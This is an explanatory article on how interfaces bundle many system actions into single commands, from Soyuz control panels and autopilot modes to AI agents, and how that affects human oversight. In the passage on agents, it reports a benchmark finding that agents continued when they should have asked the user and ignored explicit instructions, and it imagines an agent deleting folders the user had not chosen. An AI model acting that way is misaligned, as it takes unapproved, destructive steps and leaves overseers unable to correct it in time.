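# How User Interfaces Group System Actions into Commands, and What This Means for Human Oversight

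## Commands, actions and the person in charge

A user interface is the part of a machine or program that a person uses to run it: its switches, keys, menus, gauges and screens, and now often a box for typing requests. The person uses it both to give orders and to find out what state the system is in. When Xerox researchers in Palo Alto formed a working group on interface design in April 1976, they took the term to cover both the commands for operating a program and the techniques for displaying its state. The study of interfaces belongs mainly to human-computer interaction, a field between computer science and psychology. Engineers who work on aircraft, power plants and robots have a parallel tradition.

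A *command* is anything a person presses, selects or says to make a system act. A *low-level action* is a single step that the system carries out. For example, when a user selects a folder and presses "delete folder", that command might make the system remove 400 files, update its search index and free disk space. Removing one of those files is a low-level action.

The number of *actions per command* here depends on the level at which one counts. There are 400 actions if only removed files count, and 402 if the index update and the freeing of space count as one step each. The number is higher still if each write to the disk counts. None of these is the true figure, so any count of actions has to include its level.

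The user thinks only of a *concept*, the idea that the command stands for, which here is "get rid of this folder and what is in it". An interface's *vocabulary* is the set of concepts it offers. A file manager might offer a few dozen, such as open, copy, move, rename and delete.

"Folder" and "delete" belong to an *abstraction layer*, a level of description that hides the details of the level below and offers its own concepts in their place. In *Computational thinking and thinking about computing*, Wing (2008) describes abstraction as deciding which details to highlight and which to ignore. She adds that people in computing always work with at least two layers at once, the one that interests them and the one above or below it. Turner (2021) points out in *Computational Abstraction* that without abstraction, programmers would be stuck with machine code. Abstraction also helps drivers. In *Direct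 Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*, Shneiderman gives the example of a car's ignition. The engine-control computer runs complex algorithms that adapt to temperature and air pressure, while the driver turns the same key whatever the conditions.

The details a command hides sometimes matter to the user. According to the Linux manual's *unlink(2)* page, when a program asks the operating system to delete a file, the system deletes a name for the file. It frees the space only if that was the last name pointing to the file and no running program still has the file open. So a user who chooses "Delete" on a folder to make room may find the folder gone but the disk as full as before.

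### The two gulfs

*Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) supplied the terms that researchers still use for this interaction between person and machine. It treats anything a person does to a device, such as typing a line or turning a steering wheel, as an expression in an input language, and anything the device shows in return as an expression in an output language. The *gulf of execution* is the gap a person has to cross to turn a goal, such as "I want this gone", into something the machine accepts. The *gulf of evaluation* is the gap in the other direction, which the person crosses by working out from what the machine shows whether they got what they wanted.

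The width of either gulf depends on what they call semantic distance, the gap between how a person thinks about a task and the terms the interface provides. The distance is greatest when a machine's commands do little more than manipulate bits. The user of such a machine can in principle do anything, but has to translate every task into those commands.

Their example on the evaluation side is a water tank. An operator wants to control how fast the water rises, but the gauge shows only the current level, so the operator must read it, wait, read it again and calculate the rate. A second display uses the same measurements to show the rate directly, which gives the operator the information in terms of the goal and removes the need for mental arithmetic.

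Designers can narrow a gulf by adding higher-level commands in the user's own terms and letting the machine translate them into lower-level ones. Users can also practise until they know the commands from memory, but Hutchins and colleagues argue that this leaves the gulf as wide as it was. They quote an expert in the text editor vi who thinks "delete that word" while his fingers type "dw" automatically, and who asks how anything could be more direct. In their view, he is still translating his intention into the system's commands, and the system gets credit for his work.

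The designer's route also has a drawback, because a specialised command makes its own job easy but leaves neighbouring jobs awkward. Designers who want range as well as convenience keep adding commands. Hutchins and colleagues cite the programming language Lisp and the operating system UNIX. Both started with basic operations, which users combined into higher-level ones until even the experts didn't know everything the system contained. A growing system can therefore burden its operator, as UNIX did, both by putting more actions behind each command and by adding concepts to learn.

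They also briefly remark that output languages are often impoverished and frequently share no vocabulary with input languages. For oversight, the output side is more worrying than the input side. In the folder case, one press sets off about 400 actions, and the only feedback may be that an icon disappears.

### Supervisory control

Engineers faced the same problem with remotely controlled undersea vehicles. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the control of such vehicles, which carried mechanical arms and cameras. Divers were reaching depths where the work became too dangerous, and nobody knew how to build a robot that could do it alone. A compromise was to let a computer on the vehicle handle short stretches of work by itself while a person at the surface directed it.

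This arrangement is *supervisory control*. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, defines it as one in which a person uses a computer to help interpret what is happening and sets subgoals, which a computer then automatically tries to achieve. The supervisor plans, teaches the computer what to do, monitors it, discovers when it fails or finishes, intervenes, and learns from experience. Sheridan's diagrams often show two layers of computers. The upper layer exchanges commands and information with the person in human-oriented terms. The lower layer, made up of one or more computers, runs the machinery, usually at the far end of a slow or low-bandwidth communication link. Over such a link, the supervisor sees the work late or sees only part of it.

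Brooks and Sheridan's *Superman*, for example, describes a manipulator control system from the same laboratory that let an operator teach a mechanical arm to take a nut off a bolt. The arm grips the nut, gives it half a turn and pulls. If it meets more than a set resistance, the nut is still on the thread, so the arm moves back, lets go and starts again. If it meets less, the nut is free. This program takes fourteen lines. A second program, of five lines, makes the arm drop the nut into a box, and the operator can join the two and store them under a single button.

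From then on, one press removed a nut and put it away. The number of half turns this took depended on the bolt, so even here the number of actions per command was not fixed. The operator could take back control of the arm at any moment by pulling on the control stick or pressing stop. The person who pressed the button had usually taught the arm those nineteen lines, or could at least read them.

### From switches to agents

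Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, divides the years from 1940 to 1985 into three phases. Researchers began with displays and controls, then modeled the whole loop of communication and decision, including the human, and then turned to computers that help operators make decisions and carry them out. Interface styles changed along with the research, though old styles rarely died out.

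The simplest style of interface has one switch per device. Each command triggers one action (counted at the level of devices), so the number of commands grows with the number of devices. Typed commands let users run a whole routine with one word and chain routines together. But users have to remember the commands, since a blank line on a screen doesn't show which words it will accept.

Graphical interfaces reduced that load. Xerox announced its Star office computer in April 1981. Smith, Irby and colleagues explain in *The star user interface* that graphics cut down on typing and remembering, and that pictures of a familiar office made the machine less alien. Most work on the Star needed only four function keys: Delete, Move, Copy and Show Properties. The same few commands applied to every type of data, which kept the number of commands small.

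Shneiderman named this general style "direct manipulation". The objects of interest stay visible, and the user points at them or presses labelled buttons instead of composing commands. Each operation is quick and reversible and shows its effect at once. This immediate feedback narrows the gulf of evaluation, because the user can check each small step while taking it.

*Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) contrasts traditional interfaces, where the user invokes a specific operation, with modern AI, where the user describes an outcome in ordinary language and the system works out the operations. Terry and colleagues acknowledge that the idea is old, since a query in the database language SQL also describes a result and leaves the method open. Language models have made it far more general. Their running example is the request "Write me a TODO app", which doesn't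 specify the programming language, the platform or the features. Unless the system asks the user about these, it will decide them itself.

Terry and colleagues add a "process gulf" to the two older gulfs. It is the work of translating what a user wants into some control over how the system gets there. They also explain that evaluation gets harder because a generative model can produce more material than its user can take in, and because some results are hard to check even with plenty of time. For example, twelve referees spent four years on a machine-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, and could not certify that it was correct.

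An *AI agent* pursues a task by choosing and carrying out a series of actions, usually through software tools. According to the survey *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), agents call predefined functions, write and run code, use a selected set of shell commands, or look at screenshots and work the mouse and keyboard. In that last case, the agent operates an interface designed for people. If the user of the crowded disk types "free up some space", the agent may pick three folders and issue a "delete folder" command for each, and each command removes hundreds of files. The user's request now causes more actions than a single "delete folder" command did, but the larger change is that the user no longer picks the folders.

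Current agents make such choices unevenly. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, examined records of agents' actions and found that the agents could mostly click and code well enough. But they lost track of explicit instructions such as file formats and naming rules, continued when they should have asked the user, and sometimes noticed a problem without changing their plan.

The terms "gulf of evaluation" and "gulf of execution" still describe problems that users have. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026), eight people used a spreadsheet agent that paused after every step. Four said that the computed values hid the logic of the calculation, which is a gulf of evaluation. On the execution side, five hesitated to correct a step because they could not predict how the correction would affect later steps, and three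 had trouble stating their goals and constraints. The study shows that pausing the agent is not enough to remove these problems, but it cannot show how common they are, because all eight participants were in their late twenties and used language models frequently. Participants found very small steps tedious and had trouble verifying steps that bundled too many operations.

### Operating and overseeing

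The *operator* is the person who runs a system through its interface. The *overseer* is the person responsible for noticing and correcting what the system does wrong. They are often the same person, and Sheridan's list of six jobs does not separate the two roles. Planning and teaching are part of operating, monitoring, discovering failures and intervening are part of overseeing, and learning helps with both. Sheridan gives nearly the same list in *Automation*, a short later note, and admits that the proper human role in any particular setting is still hard to work out.

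It helps to distinguish operating a system from overseeing it, because a person can be good at one and bad at the other. A driver can operate a car for years without being able to tell whether the engine computer is working properly. In an office, a clerk may delete the folder while a records manager who never clicked the button answers for the 400 files. Even when one person does both, the two tasks happen at different times. Someone who asks an agent for a market analysis finishes operating it when they send the request, and then begins overseeing it.

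Designers have long thought more about the person operating a system than about the person overseeing it. Shneiderman complained in 1997 that promoters of software agents usually avoided the subject of responsibility and that their designs rarely let anyone monitor the agent's performance. Nearly thirty years later, users still have to take responsibility for their agents' decisions, but Sabouri and colleagues describe most current agents as taking a goal and returning a result without involving the user in any decision in between.

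Better interfaces can let a person operate a system with a single press or sentence, but they don't necessarily make the system less work to oversee. Oversight is worthwhile only if the overseer can find out what matters about the system's behaviour and change it in time. Both take attention, and the amount of attention a person has stays roughly fixed. Meanwhile, each command sets off more actions, the vocabulary of commands grows, or both. Some argue that this must eventually make human oversight meaningless. What can the person in charge still oversee as the system does more?

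## How one command comes to stand for many actions

A universal remote control needs few buttons because one button can control several devices, either one at a time or together. Pressing "TV" and then "power" switches on only the television, and pressing "amplifier" and then "power" switches on only the amplifier. The remote may also have a "watch a film" button, which switches on the television, the amplifier and the disc player and sets the right input on each.

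*Sharing controls*, as when the devices share the power button, reduces the number of buttons, but each command still causes only one action at the level of devices. The user orders every action individually and even needs an extra press to select the device. *Bundling actions*, as with "watch a film", makes one press cause many actions, which the user did not choose one by one and may not know about.

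Methods of grouping also differ in who works out the steps, and when.

| Method | What the user gives | Who fixes the steps, and when | Could the user list the steps beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared controls | A system, then a unit within it | The user, one step at a time | Yes, each press is one step |
| Macro | The name of a stored sequence | Whoever wrote or recorded it, before use | Yes, by reading the sequence |
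| Mode | A state for the system to enter | The designers, before use | Yes, from the manual, if the user knows which mode is on |
| Set target | A value or end state | The machine, while it runs | No, but the user may know the rule it follows |
| Play | The name of a plan and a few particulars | The designers fix the outline, and software fills in the rest after the call | Only the outline |
| Request in ordinary language | A sentence | An AI agent, after the request and often along the way | Usually not |

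### Shared controls on the Soyuz panels

Shared controls, like bundling, can make a system harder to oversee. Evidence for this comes from Soviet spacecraft, whose operators had trouble with the shared controls on their control panels. Tyapchenko (2013), who designed some of these panels, describes them in *Analysis and Synthesis of a Subsystem of the Manual Control Loop*. The Soviet space programme produced more than a hundred of the panels, which cosmonauts used to switch units of the spacecraft on and off and to see which ones were on.

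Tyapchenko arranges all such panels on a scale. At one end is a panel with a single button and a single lamp, on which the operator would take far too long to enter every command as a coded series of presses. At the other end, every unit has its own switch and lamp. On a large spacecraft, such a panel becomes too big and heavy, and nobody can work it under strong acceleration. Real panels lie in between, and two *compression coefficients* describe where. The command coefficient is the number of commands a panel can issue divided by the number of its controls. The display coefficient is the number of units the panel controls divided by the number of its indicators.

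The Soyuz-7K spacecraft of the 1960s had two panels, each with 16 buttons for selecting a system and 12 pairs of "on" and "off" buttons. To switch on a unit, a cosmonaut first pressed the button for its system and then the "on" button for the unit. Since the same 24 "on" and "off" buttons served every system, a cosmonaut could issue up to 16 × 24 = 384 commands with a panel's 40 buttons. This gives a command coefficient, or number of commands per button, of 9.6.

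Two-stage selection needs the fewest buttons when both groups of buttons are the same size, and the Soyuz-7K layout was close to that. With 39 buttons, even the best split would give only 19 × 20 = 380 commands. A third stage would save more buttons, since groups of seven, seven and eight would cover 392 commands with 22 buttons, but every command would take three presses. Tyapchenko compared several ways of selecting units and concluded that designers should stop at two stages if operators pick units in no particular order.

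The systems shared lamps as well as buttons. Each system had up to 16 units, whose names were on one face of a cylinder. When the cosmonaut selected a system, the cylinder turned to that system's face, and lamps lit up the names of the units that were on. A panel therefore showed the state of only one of the sixteen systems at a time.

The Soyuz-7K type of panel worked well for issuing commands. Tyapchenko found no significant difference in response time between it and a panel with the same kind of shared buttons but a permanent lamp for every unit. The Soyuz-7K type was also smaller and lighter, and it needed less wiring and power.

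Monitoring was harder. In ground tests at the factory, the operators' load was 1.2 to 1.3 times what it would have been with an equivalent permanent-lamp panel during checking runs, and 2 to 3 times when the spacecraft ran automatically. Compared with a conventional panel, the load was 1.6 and 4.5 times as high, respectively. Simulator studies at the Gagarin Cosmonaut Training Center in 1970 and 1973 gave similar results.

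The load rose most in automatic mode because operators did not know which system had changed. A cosmonaut who switches on a pump has already selected the pump's system, so the lamp that confirms the command is in view. But an automatic program or a radio command from the ground can change any of the sixteen systems. To find the change, operators pressed all the system buttons one after another and read the lamps after each press. These checks made up 61 percent of all operations on the right-hand panel. They did not occur on panels with permanent lamps.

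Tyapchenko attributes the extra load to the compression of commands, but his own comparison suggests that the display was the main cause. The permanent-lamp panel also had shared buttons, so the factor of 2 to 3 in automatic mode must come mostly from the hidden states. Sharing buttons may have added a smaller load, since the difference from the conventional panel was even larger, but he doesn't explain this larger difference.

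He drew two remedies from the study. One is the *principle of autonomy*, under which a single row of the display contains everything the operator needs for one system or one task. If a unit takes part in several functions, its state appears in every row used to control those functions, so the operator does not have to leave one row to check a unit in another. The other remedy is to alert the operator whenever a unit changes state, so that the operator can look only where something has happened instead of sweeping through all the systems. However, the operator then depends on the alert, and a change that fails to trigger it is as hard to notice as before.

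The exact numbers may not be reliable. Tyapchenko does not report how many operators took part, how he calculated load or how many changes the operators missed. He had also helped to develop the type of panel he was judging, although the results reflect badly on it. Cosmonauts who had trained in 1971 and 1972 made fewer status checks in 1973. He takes this as a sign of growing trust in the panel, but it could equally mean that they were checking less often than they should. The later Soyuz-T and Soyuz-TM spacecraft went back to permanent lamps. Operators preferred these, partly because the older panel did not show them the relevant information and partly, he thinks, because they were used to permanent lamps.

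### Macros and modes

A *macro* is a stored sequence of steps that runs when the user calls it. If a macro contains conditions, like the nut-removing program from the previous section, its user can tell which steps may occur and in what order, but not always how many will occur.

An interface can bundle steps and still show each one. Tyapchenko describes another type of panel, for monitoring automatic programs that each issued a series of commands. It had one group of buttons for choosing a program and another for the commands within it. A program's button lit up to confirm that the program was running, and each command's button lit up when that command succeeded. If a command did not go out by its assigned time, the operator pressed its button to issue it by hand.

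A *mode* is a system state that changes what a command does. For example, one tap to turn on a phone's flight mode switches off several radios, which is bundling, and afterwards the "call" button no longer places a call. The designers decided all of this before the tap, and a user can look it up.

By this definition, the system buttons on the Soyuz-7K were modes as well, because they determined which unit an "on" button would switch. The chosen button stayed down, so the cosmonaut could see which mode was active. Where a system changes mode less visibly, the user may give a command meant for a different mode. This is a *mode error*, and the system then behaves contrary to the operator's expectations. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of an interface for supervising drones, lists mode errors among the main failures when control passes between person and machine.

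### Set targets

When someone sets a thermostat to 20 degrees, the thermostat switches the boiler on and off as the temperature falls and rises, without a separate command each time. Nobody can list the switching times in advance, because they depend on the weather and on whether someone leaves a window open. But the user can know the rule, which is simple enough for them to predict what will happen on a cold night.

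In *Delegation Architectures*, Miller treats controlling uncrewed military vehicles as delegation, like a manager assigning work to a subordinate. He distinguishes setting a goal from giving a plan. A subordinate given a goal must achieve it by any available means or report that it can't. If the supervisor gives a plan instead, the subordinate must follow it whatever the outcome, or report that this is impossible. A macro follows a plan, so it can run perfectly and leave the user's problem unsolved, while a machine that pursues a goal can solve the problem through steps the user would have forbidden.

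The supervisor can reduce that second risk by adding limits. Miller lists negative constraints, such as "do not fly through this valley", and stipulations, which are actions or intermediate states that the solution must include. A supervisor who has to give orders long before anyone knows the circumstances can also issue a *policy*, which assigns values to possible outcomes so that the machine can compare them. Each addition narrows what the machine may do, but takes the supervisor time to think of and express.

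### Plays

A *play* gives the machine more direction than a bare target and more freedom than a macro. The term comes from team sports, where a coach names a plan the players have already learned and they work out the details on the field. Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation*, propose controlling machines the same way. They argue that the person and the machine need a shared model of the tasks, arranged in a hierarchy from whole missions down to single manoeuvres, so that the person can delegate at whichever level suits the situation.

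In Miller's prototype for planning the missions of uncrewed combat aircraft, for example, the operator first chooses one of three missions, such as "Airfield Denial". The software's task model contains an outline of that mission, in which the aircraft fly in, attack and fly out, and may have to suppress air defences before or during the attack. The operator must then supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point, normally by clicking on a map, and can then press "Finish Plan". Planning software chooses the aircraft, works out the remaining steps and reports if no plan is possible, for instance because the target is beyond the aircraft's range.

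An operator who wants more control can expand the inbound flight step, choose whether the aircraft fly in formation or dispersed, limit the altitude at take-off, and specify details down to the manoeuvres that the aircraft's control programs carry out by themselves. As few as five selections produced a workable plan for several aircraft.

A person who calls a play cannot list its steps beforehand. *Trust and Delegation* (Miller, 2014) explains why with an example from American football. In a "Hail Mary", many players run as far downfield as they can and the quarterback throws a long pass to one of them. The number of runners can vary, they can dodge and block as they like, and the quarterback can choose when to throw and to whom. Countless sequences of movements therefore count as a Hail Mary, but a running play does not, even if it gains just as much ground. A coach who calls a Hail Mary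 thus knows what kind of action will follow and can rule out some others.

A play also depends on rules that nobody states. Miller points out that the captain doesn't have to tell the team not to shoot their opponents. He calls this shared background of conventions and priorities a "backplane". Machines have only the background rules that engineers have built in, such as the routine that sends a drone to a set point when it loses its control signal. Miller wants systems for calling plays to include more of these rules. For example, the software would warn the pilot before starting a play that would run an aircraft low on fuel. He admits that the mix of explicit orders and unstated rules will sometimes produce results that the supervisor did not expect.

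Later systems divided the work behind a play among several programs. *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* (Frost, Ruff and Behymer, 2022) describes a US Air Force prototype called IMPACT, in which one operator directs vehicles in the air, on the ground and on the water to defend a base. When the operator calls for surveillance of a building, one program recommends a vehicle based on travel time, fuel and similar factors. Another calculates a route that avoids no-fly zones, and a third tracks the vehicle's progress and warns the operator if it will arrive late. *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* (Draper, Calhoun and colleagues, 2017) reports that this approach helped operators effectively manage a dozen simulated vehicles.

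The operators of IMPACT had a milder version of the cosmonauts' problem. Frost and colleagues asked 24 participants about the window that listed their tasks. Participants rated the window well overall, but they had to open a task to see how much of it was complete, and they wanted that information in the main window. The designers then added a bar under each task, with one section per subtask that fills in when the subtask finishes. The researchers had not yet tested the new version, so it is only a plausible remedy.

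*A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) tested plays in a simulated game of capture the flag with up to eight robots on each side. In the first of three experiments, people using an interface with plays succeeded more often and finished missions faster when the opponent switched unpredictably between attack and defence. In the second, people performed best when they could both use plays and steer robots from point to point by hand, although they reported slightly more workload. The third compared flexible interfaces with ones that restricted how operators could task the robots. Flexibility helped with four robots but not with eight, probably because choosing how to give an order also takes attention, and operators with eight robots had less to spare.

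### Requests in ordinary language

A play exists only if a designer has prepared it. A user who types a request to an AI agent is not limited to a menu, and the agent breaks the request into steps for that one occasion, a process called *task decomposition*. In the earlier example of the full disk, no designer had written a procedure called "free up some space", so the agent had to devise one.

How much of a command's effect is fixed in advance depends on the steps available to the agent. *Human-Friendly Control of Drones and Drone Swarms Using Natural Language* (De Cubber and Doroftei, 2026) describes a system for controlling single drones or small groups. The system converts the operator's high-level command into a structured set of tasks and carries them out using "mission primitives", basic operations programmed by its designers. It also gives the operator explicit feedback about how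 it has interpreted the task. In principle, an operator could list every type of step the system might take, but not predict which ones a given command will produce. When an agent writes and runs its own code, even the types of step are not fixed in advance.

Ordinary language also lets people ask for larger or smaller tasks. *TACOS* (Nazzari, Rubinacci and Lovera, 2025) uses a language model to let one pilot manage several drones. The pilot can control an individual drone, coordinate a group, or give the drones a high-level task to carry out as an autonomous swarm. An Airfield Denial planner gives its operator similar freedom but shows the levels on screen. In a text box, "move drone two to the left" and "search the valley" look much the same, although the second may set off hundreds of manoeuvres.

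If the system reads back its interpretation of the task, the operator can check it before the drones have gone far. But an operator may agree with the interpretation "search the valley in strips" and still object to the altitude at which the drones fly.

### What the list leaves out

*Making Abstraction Concrete* (Min, Hollan and colleagues, 2026) provides a check on this classification. It narrowed 3,128 publications to 457 that presented an interactive system with abstraction as a design approach, then sorted the techniques along six dimensions, including how much detail a system shows, what form the abstraction takes on screen and how far users can change it.

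They distinguish abstractions of *operations* from abstractions of *content*. Macros and plays group operations. A document summary groups content, as did the Soyuz-7K display when it showed one system at a time. This distinction helps explain why the Soyuz panel was quick to command but laborious to monitor. Its designers had grouped both operations and content, and the grouped content caused most of the extra monitoring.

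The survey also includes a method missing from the table, which is to group the objects without changing the operation. Min and colleagues describe graphics programs in which a user selects an attribute, such as a colour, and changes every object that has it. The "delete folder" command from the previous section works the same way on 400 files. The user knows exactly what will happen to each object but may not know which objects are in the group. For example, someone who changes every red shape in a large drawing can easily forget the red logo on the last page.

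Games have taken this method furthest. *Video games show the way to safe autonomous drone systems*, from the Swedish institute RISE, describes how its researcher Oscar Bjurling studied strategy games for ideas about drone control. Players in these games command single units, battalions or swarms of up to 32,000 drones. According to RISE, real ground control stations still handle one drone at a time, and each drone needs a safety pilot who keeps it in sight.

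Min and colleagues also consider who can change a grouping once it exists, which the table does not cover. Most of the systems in their survey offer one fixed grouping, which users have to work around when it doesn't fit. Others let users switch between several that the designers have prepared, and a few let users build their own. The operators of the undersea arm could store a new program under a button. Miller's planner was supposed to let users define new missions, but he had not implemented that part.

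A grouping can work at too high or too low a level for the user. In an *overshoot*, the level is too high, as when a summary is so short that the reader has to search the original documents for the answer. In an *undershoot*, it is too low, as when an expert has to repeat the same brush strokes to draw a set of similar objects. The same interface can do both, depending on the user and the task. Working with one system at a time was the right level of detail for a cosmonaut switching on a known unit, but an overshoot for one wondering what the automatic program had just done.

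Groupings also do not always fit into higher and lower levels. Min and colleagues criticise the common image of a "ladder" of abstraction for this reason. Tyapchenko had already met the problem in hardware, where a unit can belong to one system but take part in several functions. Under his principle of autonomy, such a unit appears in more than one row.

The survey covers research on human-computer interaction and visualisation rather than aviation or process control, and it excludes purely empirical studies. It is therefore more useful for identifying types of grouping than for judging which of them people can oversee. People normally learn what a command does by using it. In the survey, Min and colleagues call the abstraction of a language model a "moving target", because its output is too unpredictable for users to form an equally stable idea of what it will do. For example, if someone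 asks an agent to free up disk space and is happy with the result, the agent may respond to the same request next month by deleting folders it kept the first time.

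## When a simplified interface is accurate

Don Norman, who wrote *The Design of Everyday Things*, once owned a refrigerator whose temperature he couldn't set properly. It had a freezer compartment, a fresh food compartment and two controls, labelled "freezer" and "refrigerator". In Norman's account, which *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource* quotes, the machine had only one thermostat and one cooling mechanism. One control adjusted the thermostat and the other divided the cold air between the compartments. Each control therefore affected both temperatures, although a user would assume from the labels that it set only one.

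To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the mechanism supplies ten units of cold air and sends 60 percent of them to the freezer, so the freezer gets six units and the fresh food gets four. Norman wants to give the freezer seven units and keep the fresh food at four. If he raises the total until the freezer gets seven, the fresh food gets about 4.7. If he changes the split instead, the fresh food drops to three. He has to raise the total to eleven and send about 64 percent of it to the freezer. Changing one compartment therefore takes both controls, which someone who believes the labels has no reason to try.

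The controls also leave out the compressor and the coolant, but nobody needs to know about them to keep milk cold. The labels were a problem because they led Norman to expect something that did not happen. An interface can leave out a great deal and still be *accurate* for a task. It is accurate if a person who relies on it can always tell apart the situations that matter for the task and predict which of them the next command will bring about.

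### Running the machine and the model together

In *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*, Michael Heymann of the Technion in Israel and Asaf Degani of NASA turn this idea into something an engineer can check. They consider only what information the user gets, leaving aside icons, colours and layout. Their method has four parts.

The *machine* is a set of states with transitions between them. An event triggers each transition. Some events come from the user, such as a button press, and others happen automatically.

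The *task specification* sorts the machine's states into classes that the user has to tell apart. The user doesn't need to know how states within the same class differ.

The *interface* shows the user some events, lumps others together and hides the rest.

The *user model* is the simplified picture of the machine that the interface, manual and training provide. Like the machine, it has states and transitions, but usually fewer. It describes what a user would believe after learning the manual perfectly. Real users may believe something else, so an interface whose user model is accurate can still confuse people who have forgotten the manual or never read it.

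To test an interface, the engineer starts the machine and the user model together and feeds both the same events. The machine follows all of them, while the user model follows only those that the interface shows. The engineer then lists every combination of machine state and user-model state that can arise and looks for three kinds of fault:

- In an *error state*, the user model indicates one class and the machine is in another. Norman's refrigerator reached one as soon as he turned a control, since by his model the other compartment had not changed.
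- In a *restricting state*, the machine can make a change that the user model has no place for. Heymann and Degani call this a blocking state here and use the newer term elsewhere. An example is a phone that can switch itself to silent when its manual mentions no such feature.
- In an *augmenting state*, the user model includes a change that the machine cannot make, as when a manual tells the driver to press a button that does nothing while the car is moving.

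### A transmission with eight states

Heymann and Degani's main example is a simplified vehicle transmission with three speeds, Low, Medium and High. The driver changes speed by pushing a lever up or down. Within each speed, the transmission shifts by itself between "torque modes", depending on the throttle, the load and how fast the engine and vehicle are going. This gives the transmission eight states: L1, L2 and L3 in Low, M1 and M2 in Medium, and H1, H2 and H3 in High. The driver has to know which speed the transmission is in and which speed it will enter next, but not which torque mode it is in.

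The obvious display shows just the three speeds. The speed it shows is always correct, but the display is not accurate because a driver who sees only "Low" can't predict what pushing the lever up will do. Pushing it up leads to Medium from L1 or L2, but straight to High from L3.

A second design splits Low into two displays, LOW-1 and LOW-2. According to its user model, pushing the lever up leads to Medium from LOW-1 and to High from LOW-2, and an automatic up-shift moves the display from LOW-1 to LOW-2. The design fails after two steps. The transmission starts in L1 and shifts up automatically to L2, which changes the display to LOW-2. The driver then pushes the lever up, expecting High, but the transmission goes to Medium, which puts the user model and the machine in an error state.

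Heymann and Degani work out which states a display may safely merge, rather than trying one design after another. Two states *p* and *q* are *compatible* if they belong to the same class and, for every event that can occur in both, the states that follow are identical or themselves compatible. A user who doesn't know whether the machine is in *p* or *q* will therefore never be wrong about the class, whatever happens afterwards.

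The procedure first finds the incompatible pairs. The eight states form 28 pairs, and 21 of these are incompatible from the start because their two states belong to different speeds. The table shows what happens to the other seven.

| Pair | What happens after the same event | Safe to merge? |
|---|---|---|
| L1 and L3 | Pushing the lever up leads to Medium from L1 and to High from L3 | No |
| L2 and L3 | Pushing the lever up leads to Medium from L2 and to High from L3 | No |
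| L1 and L2 | An automatic up-shift leads to L2 and L3, which cannot merge | No |
| M1 and M2 | Every event leads to the same state or to a compatible pair | Yes |
| H1 and H2, H1 and H3, H2 and H3 | Every event leads to the same state or to a compatible pair | Yes |

L1 and L2 should not be merged, because after one automatic up-shift the transmission could be in L2 or L3, and the driver would not know which. This is the pair designers get wrong, since pushing the lever up leads to Medium from either state. The procedure finds the problem on its second pass, because it rechecks the undecided pairs until a pass finds nothing new.

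M1 and M2, by contrast, are safe to merge. Pushing the lever up from either leads to High, where all three torque modes are compatible. Pushing it down from either must lead to the same torque mode in Low, because no two torque modes in Low are compatible.

The engineer next collects states into the largest possible groups in which every pair is compatible, then chooses a set of groups that covers every state and has no redundant group. For the transmission, the groups are L1, L2, L3, Medium and High, so the driver needs a display with five states despite caring about only three speeds. The engineer then draws the transitions between groups. Finally, the display can drop any event that never moves the user from one group to another, and it can show two events as one if they always have the same effect. Neither simplification is possible for the transmission.

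In a second example, the method reduces a machine with nine states and 25 transitions to an interface with five states and 16 transitions. A state in that machine can belong to two groups at once. The same machine can also have several irreducible interfaces, and Heymann and Degani leave the choice between them to designers, who know more about users' preferences and about what is easy to build. They also admit that the results are not always intuitive.

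The method finds the smallest accurate interface only among those that hide or group existing events. It cannot split an event, and it treats every automatic up-shift as the same event. A better sensor could therefore allow a simpler interface that is still accurate. If the transmission signaled separately when it entered or left L3, a lamp lit only in L3 would show the driver that the next push leads to High. L1 and L2 could then share a display, and four states would be enough.

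The compatibility rule also has a gap. It compares two states only on events that can occur in both, so it can merge a state in which a command works with one in which it does nothing. The resulting interface has no error or restricting states, but it may have augmenting states, which the designer needs to check for separately.

### One button, six descents

An airliner's autopilot has many more states than this transmission. Pilots can press a single button to have a function called vertical navigation, or VNAV, manage altitude and speed. The function selects target altitudes and speeds and determines how to use pitch and thrust to reach them. In the previous section's terms, the button sets a target and leaves the steps to the machine.

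In *A Cognitive Engineering Analysis of the Vertical Navigation (VNAV) Function* (2001), Sherry, Feary and colleagues examined a NASA research version of the function that they consider representative of those in modern airliners. They modelled it as a table of situations, goals and behaviours, and listed the buttons that invoked each behaviour and the display labels that went with it. Earlier work by two of them found that a typical VNAV function selects its altitude target from a list of sixteen and its speed target from a list of twenty-six. Pilots generally know only the few targets that come up often.

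During climb and cruise, the button is easy to understand, because the function has only one way to climb, one way to stay level and one way to descend. In descent, it calculates an ideal path towards the runway and tries to get the aircraft onto it. Pressing the button can then lead to any of six behaviours:

- following the path
- returning to the path after starting down too late
- converging on the path after starting down too early
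- holding an altitude
- leaving the path to protect the aircraft's speed
- descending in a holding pattern until the pilot ends it.

The aircraft's position relative to the path mainly determines which of these the pilot gets. The function also switches between them automatically as the situation changes. For example, if the aircraft exceeds the speed the path requires by a certain margin, typically 20 knots, the function stops tracking the path and controls speed instead. Cockpit displays generally do not show that margin.

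The pilot's main display shows, in a line of text, how the autopilot is controlling speed and altitude. In the version that Sherry and colleagues examined, the label for controlling speed with pitch while the engines idle covers four behaviours, including returning to the planned flight path after a late start and leaving it to keep speed within limits. To tell which of the four is happening, pilots have to check several other instruments and apply rules from memory.

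This matters when air traffic control asks a pilot to descend faster. In most kinds of descent, extending the airbrakes makes the aircraft descend faster. But while VNAV is tracking the path, the path fixes the rate of descent, so the airbrakes have no effect on it. Several airline pilots described the path-tracking behaviour as a "vertical speed" or "flight path angle" mode. Sherry and colleagues call these descriptions good approximations that can still mislead.

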